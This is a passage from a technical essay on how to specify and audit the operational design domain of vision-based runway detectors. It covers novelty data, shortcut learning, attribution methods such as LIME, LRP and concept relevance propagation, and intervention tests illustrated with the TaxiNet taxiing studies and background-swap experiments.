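| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, processed as 2,000 ft |
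| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside it if a missing parameter were included | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, at an air temperature unlike that in the training data |

The formal definition of a corner case requires only one parameter to be at its limit, which would include every edge case, but all of the paper's examples have two parameters at their limits. Some corner cases are infeasible and count as outliers, such as Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, since no airport has a runway that high.

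The novelty example works because the speed of sound rises with temperature, so an aircraft flying at the same airspeed has a lower Mach number in warmer air. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number cannot distinguish a slower aircraft from a warmer day, and it will respond as if the air were the same as in its training data. In the paper's figure, an input of Mach 0.3 gets the response suited to Mach 0.225.

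The figure exaggerates the effect. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature, and standard air at 14,000 feet is at about −13 °C. Temperature alone would turn Mach 0.3 into Mach 0.225 only if the air were at about 190 °C. On a day 20 °C warmer than standard, Mach 0.3 would become about 0.29. Temperature does change the Mach number, but whether the missing parameter matters depends on the size of the effect, so a tolerance is useful.

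### An image inside the ODD on paper and outside it in substance

A runway detector can have the same problem. Suppose its ODD declares two parameters from LARD 2.0, a distance of 280 to 6,000 metres before the threshold and a descent path of 1.8° to 5.2°. Three aircraft approach three airports, and each takes an image 3,000 metres before the threshold on a 3° path. All three images are well inside both ranges.

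With the LARD 2.0 image size and field of view, a runway 45 metres wide is about 13 pixels across at this distance. Each stripe at its threshold is about half a pixel wide, so the detector has to rely mainly on the runway's outline. Suppose the detector needs a brightness difference of at least 20, on a scale from 0 to 255, between the pavement and the land. The brightness values and error rates below are invented.

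| Airport | Pavement brightness | Land brightness | Difference | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt among green fields | 70 | 110 | 40 | 1% |
| Asphalt in red soil | 70 | 130 | 60 | 1% |
| Pale concrete in pale sand | 190 | 200 | 10 | 30% |

The declared parameters do not determine the image, since three different images share one value of *p*. Leaving land colour itself off the list was reasonable, because the difference between green fields and red soil does no harm. But the list also omits the contrast at the runway's edge, which this detector responds to, and the error rates within one cell differ by 29 percentage points.

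If the developers add a third parameter, "edge contrast of at least 20", the desert image falls outside the ODD. The image was already novelty data, but nobody could have labelled it that way before someone thought of contrast. The other conditions in the LARD 2.0 ODD would not have excluded it, because the desert runway has threshold markings and the weather is good.

Adding contrast to the list is one way to correct the ODD. The developers could also train the detector on more desert runways until the error rate falls. Contrast might then not need to be on the list, so the right list depends on the detector as well as the airports.

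### Whether a monitor could detect novelty data

Kaakai and colleagues warn that novelty data "may not be detectable through operational monitoring", meaning checks run during flight. They reason that if the system could detect such data, the developers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter, and the data would not be novelty.

This assumes that developers declare everything they can detect, but they may not think to declare some detectable features. Every undeclared factor in the audit of LARD 2.0 was measurable in some way. The edge contrast in the desert example is the difference between two brightness values, which is easy to calculate once the system knows roughly where the runway should be.

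Dario and colleagues' experiment supports this objection. One of their monitors measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, edge content and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), none of which is a parameter in the LARD ODD. The monitor learned the usual range of each property from the training images and rejected any image with a value outside that range. It rejected every image on which the strongest brightness change or the strongest noise made the detector fail, although it had no information about what had changed.

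The warning is still partly right. With medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the monitor rejected only about one in six of the images on which the detector failed. On unaltered images, it caught about a fifth of the failures, but it also rejected images that the detector had handled correctly, which made up 15% of all images. Averages over a whole image will often miss a local change, such as a shadow across the threshold or an unusual paint layout.

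Kaakai and colleagues also suggest checking whether the output is plausible, such as whether a runway detector's box is far larger than any runway could look from that distance. This catches only errors that produce an impossible result, so it may miss a box drawn around a nearby taxiway. They therefore mainly recommend identifying the parameters thoroughly during development. They expect developers to discover some novelty data only in testing, validation or service, and then to revise the ODD.

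### The case for a finite list

A fairly short list may well be enough for runways, because they are among the most standardised objects a vision system might have to find. Cappi and colleagues note that this standardisation reduces the variety of runway markings, widths and lengths in their data. A runway detector therefore has a narrower task than a pedestrian detector.

But standards cover the runway, not the land around it. They help least at long range, where the detector cannot resolve the markings. The world has a finite number of runways, but each one looks different depending on the season, the time of day and the age of its paint.

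Human pilots land at airports they have never seen before, apparently using a few cues, such as the runway's outline and markings. This suggests that a few properties contain enough information for the task. It also supports Cappi and colleagues' suggestion to limit the list to situations that a human could handle.

This shows that a detector could work from a few properties, but not that a particular trained detector does. D'Amour and colleagues note that image classifiers often fail after changes that people find easy to handle. Cappi and colleagues mention that a network might use the texture of the runway surface, which people can hardly see. A list based on human abilities may therefore omit factors specific to the network.

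The tolerance in sense (c) is probably the best reason to hope that a finite list exists. Most of the countless differences between airports may have almost no effect on a well-trained detector, and a tolerance lets the list omit them. The list needs only the factors with a large effect, and there may be few of these.

Small effects can add up. If the tolerance is one percentage point, twelve factors that each raise the error rate by half a point would all pass individual tests, but an airport with all twelve could have an error rate six points higher. The tolerance has to apply to combinations of factors as well as to each factor alone.

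A finite list in sense (c) may well exist for a given detector, tolerance and population of airports. Nobody can confirm that a list is complete in this sense just by reading it, so anyone judging one should treat its completeness as a hypothesis about a specific version of the detector. The developers should state the tolerance and report which undeclared factors, and which combinations of them, they tested.

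## Finding the image features a detector relies on

The features a detector uses depend on its training data and on how neural networks learn. An auditor who considers both will have some idea of what to look for before examining the network.

### Why training produces shortcuts

A runway detector's training data contain no definition of a runway, so training favours any feature that makes the predicted boxes more accurate. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper showed that a network can rely on a highly available feature over a more predictive one.

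Hermann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two features. One feature gave the right answer 90% of the time. The other was less reliable, at 85% in some of the tests, but they made it up to 64 times as prominent in the input. Because the features were correlated, even the statistically best classifier would make some use of the less reliable one, so they measured how much more each network relied on it than that classifier did. When the less reliable feature was prominent enough, the networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were nearly free of this bias.

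They then repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours indicated the right answer. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the circle's colour when the circle covered more pixels than the square, even if the square's colour was more reliable. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why many classifiers rely on the background, which usually covers more of the image than the object does.

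Runways are an extreme case. In a LARD 2.0 image taken from 6,000 metres, a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long covers about 90 of roughly a million pixels. But the experiments used classifiers, and a detector also has to locate the object. Context helps with that only if it has a consistent position relative to the runway, as a parallel taxiway or a strip of mown grass does. Fields that fill the whole image do not show where the runway is, but their colour can still matter indirectly, because the network may learn to rely on a certain contrast at the runway's edge.

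*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds two more explanations. Models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones. This could well happen at long range, where a little blur can destroy the outline of a runway but hardly changes the land around it. Large networks can also memorise exceptions, so if a few training runways lack the usual surroundings, the network may memorise those images and keep relying on the surroundings everywhere else. Adding a few counterexamples to the training data may therefore not remove a shortcut.

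### Correlations in the world and in the sample

The survey calls a misleading correlation *world-induced* if it exists in reality and *sampling-induced* if data collection creates it. Large airports usually have taxiways beside their runways, so the link between runways and taxiways is world-induced. A link between desert terrain and concrete runways might be sampling-induced if the dataset includes only a few desert airports.

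Such links can easily arise by chance. Suppose half of all desert runways are asphalt and half are concrete. If the training set includes two desert airports with one runway each, there is a 50% chance that both runways have the same surface, which would leave the network with no examples of the other surface in a desert. With ten desert airports, the chance falls to 1 in 512. The same calculation applies to every other trait that half of the airports have, so two desert airports will match on about half of these traits by chance.

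Adding more airports will usually break a sampling-induced correlation, and testing on held-out airports may expose it. A world-induced correlation is harder to find this way because it also holds at most of the held-out airports. To test for it, developers have to deliberately look for exceptions, such as a runway without a parallel taxiway.

### How many pixels the runway and its markings occupy

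Simple geometry shows which features are available at each distance. A LARD 2.0 image is 1,024 pixels wide and covers 60°, so half the image is 512 pixels and covers 30°. The focal length in pixels is therefore 512 / tan 30°, or about 887. An object near the centre of the image that faces the camera has a width in pixels of

887 × (width in metres) / (distance in metres).

Calculating the length of a threshold stripe in the image takes a further step because the camera sees the ground at a shallow angle. The last column below assumes stripes 30 metres long, a level camera and a 3° descent path that reaches the ground 305 metres beyond the threshold.

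| Distance to the threshold | Width of a 45 m runway | Width of a 1.8 m stripe | Height of a 30 m stripe in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 0.27 pixels | 0.24 pixels |
| 4,500 m | 8.9 pixels | 0.35 pixels | 0.33 pixels |
| 2,500 m | 16 pixels | 0.64 pixels | 0.62 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 40 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 1.8 pixels |
| 280 m | 143 pixels | 5.7 pixels | 9.4 pixels |

At 6,000 metres, the whole set of threshold markings is about seven pixels wide and a quarter of a pixel high, so at most it makes the end of the runway slightly paler. If the gaps between the stripes are as wide as the stripes, the camera cannot separate them until each stripe is at least one pixel wide, which happens at about 1,600 metres. The individual stripes are therefore visible in less than a quarter of the declared distance range. Bougacha and colleagues planned ten images of each runway for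 each of three approach segments, so about 80% of the planned images are from beyond 1,600 metres.

The figures are lower still if developers shrink the images before passing them to the detector. At an image width of 640 pixels, for example, the runway is about four pixels wide at 6,000 metres.

For most of the approach, the detector therefore cannot use the markings that the ODD requires. It has to rely on the outline of the pavement, its contrast with the land and the layout of the area around it. At long range, a motorway can have the same outline, so the detector has to make some use of context.

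### When context is legitimate

A detector may rely on context that the ODD guarantees. For example, if every runway in the ODD has a cleared, level strip of ground along each side, the detector may depend on that strip, which is arguably part of what defines a runway. A detector may also use context that is helpful but not necessary. A parallel taxiway may increase its confidence, for example, as long as it still finds runways that have no taxiway. Cappi and colleagues apply the same standard to tyre marks.

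Any context that the detector needs but the ODD does not guarantee is a shortcut feature, even if the correlation is world-induced. For example, most large airports have parallel taxiways, but a detector that needs one will fail at an airport without one.

Whether a detector's reliance on a feature is reasonable can also depend on distance. Relying on the cleared strip is easy to defend at 6,000 metres. But at 280 metres, where the runway is 143 pixels wide and its markings are clear, a detector that still needs the surroundings has probably learned the wrong features. An auditor should therefore examine each segment of the approach separately, because an average over all distances could hide this reliance at close range.

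### Attribution maps and BE-LIME

To find out which image features a detector uses, researchers often start with an *attribution map*, which scores each part of an image by how much it contributed to one output. They usually view the map as a heatmap over the image.

One way to make such a map is to hide parts of the image and record what changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues published a method of this family called BE-LIME in 2025, and Bougacha and colleagues list it among the studies of detectors trained on LARD. Its name refers to LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification* (2023) describes the basic LIME procedure, which has these steps:

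1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. Make many copies of the image, and hide a random selection of superpixels in each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Fit a simple model, such as ridge regression, that predicts the score from which superpixels were visible. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.
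5. Take the superpixels with the largest coefficients as the explanation.

A detector may output several boxes, so the auditor has to choose one to explain. The score for each altered copy of the image can then be the confidence of the box that best matches the chosen one. LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a regulator could use it without access to the network's weights.

Small runways are hard to isolate with any method of this kind. If LIME divides a LARD 2.0 image into 100 superpixels, each has about 10,000 pixels. The runway at 6,000 metres would fill less than 1% of one superpixel, unless the division followed its outline. LIME would then show that the superpixel matters, but not whether the detector relied on the runway or the grass beside it. Smaller superpixels help, but LIME then needs more copies of the image to estimate all the coefficients.

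Covering parts of an image also creates images unlike any in the training data. A grey patch over a taxiway removes the taxiway but adds new straight edges, and either change could affect the score. An auditor can check whether the added edges matter by repeating the test with a different fill, such as blurred ground or texture from a nearby field.

### Tracing a detection back through the network

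An auditor can also make an attribution map by working backwards from the output. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the auditor chooses one box and takes the network's score for it as the total relevance. LRP divides this total among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8, and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. LRP needs the network's weights, but it is much faster than methods that hide parts of the image. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) reports that those methods can take minutes per image, while methods like its own take seconds.

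With either kind of map, the auditor can calculate the share of positive attribution that falls outside the runway. A large share suggests that the detector uses context, but when the runway is small, blur in the map can also produce a large share. At 6,000 metres, the runway's box is about 7 by 16 pixels, or 112 pixels. If blurring spreads the attribution evenly over the box and three pixels beyond it on every side, the attribution covers 13 by 22 pixels, or 286. About 61% of it then falls outside the box, even if the detector used only the runway.

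The box can also contain a lot of background. At a roll of 30°, which LARD 2.0 permits at this distance, the runway covers only about 41% of its upright box, so grass in the corners would count as runway. It is better to use the outline from the four labelled corners, exclude a narrow band around it, and compare only images from similar distances. The band needs to be recorded separately because it contains the contrast at the runway's edge.

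### Concept relevance propagation

Dreyer and colleagues found that heatmaps for object detectors often resemble the predicted box and so add little information. Even if a heatmap highlights only the runway, it does not show whether the detector used the runway's shape, brightness or texture.

*Concept relevance propagation* (CRP) tries to separate these. Dreyer and colleagues extended it to detectors, including YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, which they had trained on photographs of everyday objects. They treat each channel in a layer as a separate concept. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. The procedure is as follows:

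1. Choose one predicted box and use LRP to trace its score back to a layer inside the network.
2. Add up the relevance in each channel of that layer, and rank the channels.
3. Take one channel, set the relevance of the others to zero, and continue back to the pixels. This gives a heatmap for that concept alone.
4. Find the images in which the channel had the most relevance, and crop them to the important parts, so that a person can try to name the concept.
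5. Use the known outline or box of the object to calculate how much of the concept's relevance falls on the background.

In one example from the CRP paper, a network used the hurdle in a show-jumping photograph to recognise the horse. An ordinary heatmap would show only that some pixels around the horse mattered. CRP identified a channel that responded to vertical bars and showed that those bars were in the hurdle. In a runway image, CRP might separate a channel for long parallel lines from one for green texture, and show that the parallel lines belong to a taxiway.

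To check the rankings, Dreyer and colleagues switched off the channels in order of relevance and measured how much the score for the box fell. They also started with every channel off and restored the most relevant ones first. Relevance identified the channels that affect the score better than activation, which is how strongly a channel responds, especially in images with several objects. A channel may respond strongly to a horse's rider and play no part in detecting the horse. The same problem occurs at airports with several runways, where a channel may respond to the runway next to the one in the box.

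### Content and style in a runway model

Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, applied a related method to runways. They studied the landing system's second stage, which locates the runway's corners in a cropped image, so their results do not describe a detector. They trained their model on LARD 2.0 images from X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps.

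The model is a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into square patches. Each 224-pixel-wide crop has 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the network describes each patch with 384 numbers. Individually, these numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so Valentin and colleagues used an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 recurring patterns, or *atoms*. A combination of at most eight atoms approximates each patch's description. The atoms accounted for over 90% of the variation.

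They then sorted the atoms by how evenly they occurred across the four image sources. For each atom, they calculated the share of each source's patches in which it was active, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. An atom that is active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches scores 0.07, while one with 20%, 1%, 1% and 1% scores 1.43. They called the more even half of the atoms "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". In a small selection they inspected, contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, pavement edges and the horizon, and stylistic ones to rendering artefacts and ground textures.

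Finally, they estimated how much the model relied on each atom by multiplying the atom's last-layer weight by its average activity. Contentful atoms accounted for 82% of the total and stylistic ones for 18%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points over five training runs.

The 82% offers limited reassurance because the score depends on how often an atom is active. Suppose half the atoms are contentful and active in 10% of patches from every source, while the other half are stylistic and each active in 10% of patches from only one source. If the sources are equally large and the atoms have equal weights and strengths, the contentful half gets 80% of the total. Yet on images from its own source, a stylistic atom would matter as much as a contentful one. Real stylistic atoms are probably less confined to one source, but a breakdown by image source would be more informative than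 the average.

The score also did not track performance. Valentin and colleagues trained a second version of the model from random weights instead of weights already trained on general images. Contentful atoms accounted for 80% of its reliance, almost the same share as in the first model, but its median error on the test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first.

For an ODD, the larger problem is that "contentful" here means only that an atom is about equally common in all four sources. The sources show many of the same airports. If most of these airports have grass beside the runway, an atom for grass could be equally common in all four sources and so count as contentful. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method would misclassify anything the sources share, and give clear skies as an example. The method can therefore reveal traces of a particular image generator,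 but is poorly suited to finding missing airport parameters. Grouping the images by landscape or pavement instead of by source would adapt it to that purpose.

### What explanation methods miss

A heatmap of important places in the image cannot single out a change in exposure, a slight loss of focus or sensor noise, because these affect every pixel. If noise weakens the runway's edge, the heatmap may still highlight the edge and look normal. This limitation matters because noise and brightness caused some of the largest increases in errors when Dario and colleagues altered LARD images.

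Missed runways are also hard to explain. LRP and CRP start from the score of a predicted box, but when the detector misses a runway, there may be no box. An auditor can sometimes start from a low-confidence candidate box that is in the right place but that the detector would normally discard. Without one, the auditor can only study similar images in which the detector found the runway.

A person still has to interpret the results, and people tend to recognise what they already suspect. A bright line on a heatmap could be the pavement's edge, a shadow along it or the change from asphalt to sand. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, recommend that experts list suspicious features in advance. This makes the judgements more consistent, but that list will also omit any feature nobody thought of.

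Their experiment also shows that explanations can reflect the strength of a bias only weakly. They trained five versions of a network to distinguish photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, varying the proportion of men and women in each group. They then used Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, and counted how many of 200 heatmaps for each version focused on the face, hair or gender-specific headwear. The count was 32 for the version trained on balanced data and 38 for the versions in which the doctors were all men or all women. A measure of unfairness based on the networks' accuracy for each group varied far more, from 2.0 points for the balanced version to 25.9 for the most biased one. Without the balanced version, they could not have known how close 38 was to normal. The networks were of an old design, but auditors still need a comparison. An auditor who finds that a runway detector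 places 30% of its attribution on the fields needs to know the figure for a detector known to work well over other kinds of land.

Concept-based methods can also have a background bias. Many of them test whether a network represents a concept chosen by the auditor, such as "threshold markings". The auditor collects images in which people have outlined the concept, and trains a linear classifier to detect it from the network's internal values. If all the example markings are on runways surrounded by grass, the classifier may learn to recognise the grass as well. It could then fail to detect markings in a desert, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the network does not recognise them there.

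In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested whether concept classifiers depend on the background, using more than 50 concepts and seven networks. They cut objects out of images and placed them on photographs of other places, generated scenes and mosaics of several backgrounds. The classifiers often did depend on the background, and some worked less well on road scenes, which would matter for a concept such as "animal" in a self-driving car.

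To find the source of the problem, they also propose retraining the concept classifier on examples with random backgrounds. If the retrained classifier works equally well on all backgrounds, the original examples caused the problem. If it still fails on certain backgrounds, the network itself may represent the concept differently there. Even a single round of background replacement gave useful results, so the check takes little enough work to do routinely. It would be less reliable for distant runways, because cutting out an object seven pixels wide also changes its edge.

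### From suspects to causes

None of these methods can show that an undeclared factor causes a detector to fail. An attribution map describes how one network arrived at one output on an unchanged image, not what the output would have been if the fields had been brown. LIME can hide a patch of grass, but that is different from changing its colour. The channel tests switch off one channel in the network, which does not correspond to any difference between airports. Valentin and colleagues leave the removal of individual atoms to future work.

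Attribution results are still useful for deciding what to test. If attribution repeatedly falls on parallel taxiways at long range, the detector may rely on them, and the developers can test this by editing taxiways out of some images. The record for each suspected feature should include the distances, airports and image sources where it appeared, and the detector version, since a retrained network may use different features.

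A factor that never appears in the maps may still be important, so developers should always test exposure, focus and sensor noise, along with any other factor that the audit of the parameter list marked as undeclared and nearly constant in the data.

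## Testing invariance by changing one factor at a time

Developers can use an *intervention test* to check whether a detector relies on a suspected feature, such as green fields. They change that one factor in an image or simulation, keep everything else fixed, including the runway, and compare the detector's outputs. If the output stays within a stated margin, the detector is *invariant* to that factor.

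### The procedure

1. Choose a factor and the values to compare, such as green fields and brown fields.
2. Set the margin, which is the largest change in the output that the landing system can accept.
3. Collect images from every segment of the approach and many airports. Make a second version of each image in which only the chosen factor differs, either in a simulator or by editing.
4. Run the same version of the detector on both images, with the same confidence threshold.
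5. Compare the images pair by pair. Count the runways that the detector found only in the original and those it found only in the changed version, and measure how far each box moved.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the change and check whether the whole interval is inside the margin.

Testers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they may be tempted to pick one that the detector meets. The margin may also need to vary with distance. If the box around a runway moves one pixel sideways, the IoU between the old and new boxes is about 0.75 at 6,000 metres but 0.99 at 280 metres.

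A simulator is the simplest way to change one factor and hold everything else fixed. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can change the light, the weather, the runway's appearance and obstructions such as birds while keeping the flight path, camera and runway geometry the same. The paper uses it to evaluate navigation methods that combine two cameras with motion sensors, and reports no results for a runway detector. The simulator includes six airports in urban, desert, mountainous and coastal settings. Comparing the desert airport with a coastal one would not be an intervention test, because the runways also differ in length and layout.

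Many simulator settings change several things at once. Moving the clock from noon to 4 pm, for example, lowers the sun, dims the scene and lengthens the shadows. If the detector's output changes, the developers still have to find out which of these caused it.

### Shadows and tyre marks in TaxiNet

Two studies of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the ground, show how researchers can do this. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The methods for tracing TaxiNet's failures also apply to runway detectors, but its failure rates do not, because it works from a painted line a short distance away and does not draw boxes around a runway seen on approach.

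Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it in the X-Plane simulator. Boeing did not at first tell the outside researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. They varied six parameters:

- the aircraft's starting distance to the side of the centreline, up to 8 metres
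- its starting point along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- its starting heading, up to 30° off
- the type of cloud
- the amount of rain
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm

Boeing had already set the requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since many runs started further away than that, Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there until the 30-second run ended. In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When they reran the failed cases with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always met the requirement, which showed that the network had caused the failures and not the controller.

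All six parameters changed from run to run, so these figures do not explain the failures. Plotting the results against each parameter explained some of the failures. For example, TaxiNet failed consistently in the dim light of early morning. But it also did badly from 2 to 3 pm under a clear sky, although the runway was bright and TaxiNet did very well at noon. Dark stratus clouds made its performance worse at 8 am and better at 2 pm.

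Fremont and colleagues compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test this explanation, they ran cloudless simulations that varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Turning shadows off removes every shadow in the scene, so the test can't isolate the effect of the aircraft's own shadow, but that shadow is the obvious candidate.

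Shadow was not one of the six parameters. It depended on two of them, time and cloud, but neither predicted it well alone. A condition such as "clear daylight", which the LARD ODD uses, would have included the afternoons on which TaxiNet failed.

The search originally also included a tyre mark drawn on the runway, with variable position and appearance. Fremont and colleagues removed it after finding in experiments that its effect was negligible. An auditor would hope for this result, but the paper reports it only in a footnote, without figures or a margin, so readers cannot judge how small the effect was. The result also applies to only one network on one runway.

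### What retraining fixed in TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as the original.

| Version | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random values of the six parameters | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread | The same ranges, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
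| Specialised | Extra weight on the start of the runway and on an intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Generic retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but it did not fix a failure at a runway intersection. A second runway crosses the test runway about 1,450 metres along and interrupts its centreline and edge markings. The original network steered off the runway there, and the evenly spread version still could not handle the intersection. The specialised version rarely left the runway there, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline and did worse than the generic and evenly spread versions on the rest of the runway.

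Adding more images of the intersection did not help either. Enlarging the generic training set by 20% and continuing training raised the share of successful runs from 82% to 85% when the extra images were also generic, but lowered it to 73% when they all showed the intersection. Developers who retrain a detector to fix one factor therefore need to repeat the tests for the others.

### A side marking mistaken for the centreline

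Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) also studied TaxiNet in X-Plane, in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings on a stretch of runway into a grid of about a million starting states. They then calculated which of these would lead the aircraft to end up at least 10 metres from the centreline, once for the morning and once for the night.

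In the morning, the unsafe region was unusually large for aircraft that started 110 metres along, on the right-hand side. Chakraborty and Bansal followed one of these aircraft and looked at the images its camera recorded. The network seemed to be treating a painted marking at the side of the runway as the centreline. They checked this in two ways:

- They covered the marking with a patch in the colour of the runway. From the same starting state, the aircraft then taxied successfully.
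- They took a night image from the same state, in which the marking was barely visible, and blended in the morning version of the marking at different strengths. The rest of the image stayed the same. The brighter the marking, the larger the error in the network's estimate of its position.

The graded test adds a good deal to the evidence from the patch test. A patch could change the output through side effects, such as adding new edges, but these would not explain an error that grows with the brightness of the marking.

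The aircraft did better at night at this spot because the misleading marking was not visible to the network. At 190 metres along the runway, it did worse at night. When it started near the left edge, the centreline was not clearly visible and the aircraft left the runway, though it succeeded from the same state in the morning. Averaging the results over the whole runway might have partly cancelled out these effects and made night seem less important than it was. This is a reason to report a runway detector's results separately for each segment of the approach.

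The side-marking failure was also hard to find by chance, taking an average of 145 random simulation runs to appear once. At that rate, 100 random runs have a 50% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 430 runs.

### Intervention tests on approach systems

Few published studies apply this method to systems that view the runway from the air. The closest is *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), which uses LARD 2.0 images and a YOLO network that predicts the runway's box and corners. The study varies the camera's roll and the image's contrast, separately and together. Of the two, only roll is a declared parameter in LARD 2.0. Because the contrast change applies to the whole image, it imitates cloud or glare better than it imitates a runway whose pavement resembles the surrounding sand. The brightness, blur,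 fog and noise tests by Dario and colleagues also altered whole images.

Other studies are further from what an auditor needs. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) compares camera images from the same aircraft state under different environmental conditions, but for a system that estimates the aircraft's position from points on the runway. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) varies where the aircraft starts and adds errors to its estimated state, neither of which changes how the airport looks. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tests runway detectors on night images, which its real data lacked. Night differs from day in many ways, so a drop in performance would not show which factor caused it.

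None of these studies appears to isolate the colour of the land, the shadows of buildings or the pavement material. Developers with a flight simulator could test at least the shadows fairly easily. For the other factors, and for real photographs, they will probably have to edit images.

### Swapping the background

One way to edit an image is to keep the object and replace everything around it. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) separate the object from its background with a mask, fill the hole it leaves, and paste the object onto a different background. They use the resulting images to train image classifiers, but the same steps can produce image pairs for an invariance test.

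*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five object detectors on everyday photographs with swapped backgrounds. The new backgrounds were chosen to contain no detectable objects, so that any detection would have to come from the pasted object. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. Much of this increase did not show up in average precision. For example, the detector with the 227% increase kept 89% of its original average precision.

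Both figures can be true because a large relative increase may start from a small number. A detector that misses 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after a 227% increase. False detections also fell by 33% to 61%, which helps precision. A test for invariance should therefore count lost detections directly.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also looked at candidate boxes, including those with too little confidence to count as detections. On the backgrounds least typical of the object, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only about 3%. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects. If runway detectors behave the same way, a landing system could not solve the problem by accepting less confident boxes.

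Cutting and pasting might itself cause misses, so they repeated the analysis on unedited photographs, sorting objects by how often that kind of object occurs in that kind of scene. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. This supports the result of the swaps, although unusual scenes may also differ in other ways, such as object size.

Background swaps are harder with runways. At 6,000 metres, a mask that is wrong by one pixel on each side changes the runway's width by almost a third. Roder and Schweighofer found that masks that cut into the object harmed their training method much more than masks that included some background. In a test, however, a mask that includes background leaves a strip of the old grass beside the runway. The contrast at the runway's edge then stays the same, so the test may miss a detector's reliance on that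 contrast.

They also acknowledge that some of their pasted objects end up in unrealistic places. A runway needs ground at the right angle, a horizon at the right height and shadows that fall in one direction. A full swap also removes the taxiways, the cleared strip and the fields all at once, so it can show that a detector relies on context, but not which part of the context it relies on. Recolouring the existing land without changing its layout is a better way to test land colour alone.

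### Generative edits and their artefacts

Generative image editors can make such changes from a written instruction. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) used one in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* to change the weather and style of photographs and the colour or material of objects in them. They then tested 13 segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class.

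These editors often change more than the instruction asks for. Yin and colleagues use the term "edits leakage" for changes that spread into surrounding areas, and report that artefacts are particularly common along object boundaries. A runway detector may depend heavily on those boundaries. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) reports that one type of editor also put unwanted objects into new backgrounds, and that training on images from another type lowered detection performance. If an editor turns fields into desert and adds a straight road, the detector's response to the road will look like a response to the desert.

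The most useful control is to send the image through the editor without asking for a change. Yin and colleagues measured how well the models' output matched the correct labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score on one dataset was 84.4 for the original photographs, 83.2 after reconstruction without an edit, 80.5 after colour changes and 60.0 after material changes. Reconstruction therefore accounts for about 1.2 points, which is nearly a third of the apparent loss from colour changes but only about a twentieth of the apparent loss from material changes.

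*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same control to a model that answers questions about images. Removing an object changed 9.4% of the answers, and an instruction to preserve the image changed 3.6%. Without the control, an evaluator might have attributed the full 9.4% to the missing object.

A runway test should compare the edited image with the reconstructed one, because the editor has processed both. It should also report the difference between the reconstructed image and the original. If that difference alone exceeds the margin, the editor is unsuitable for the test.

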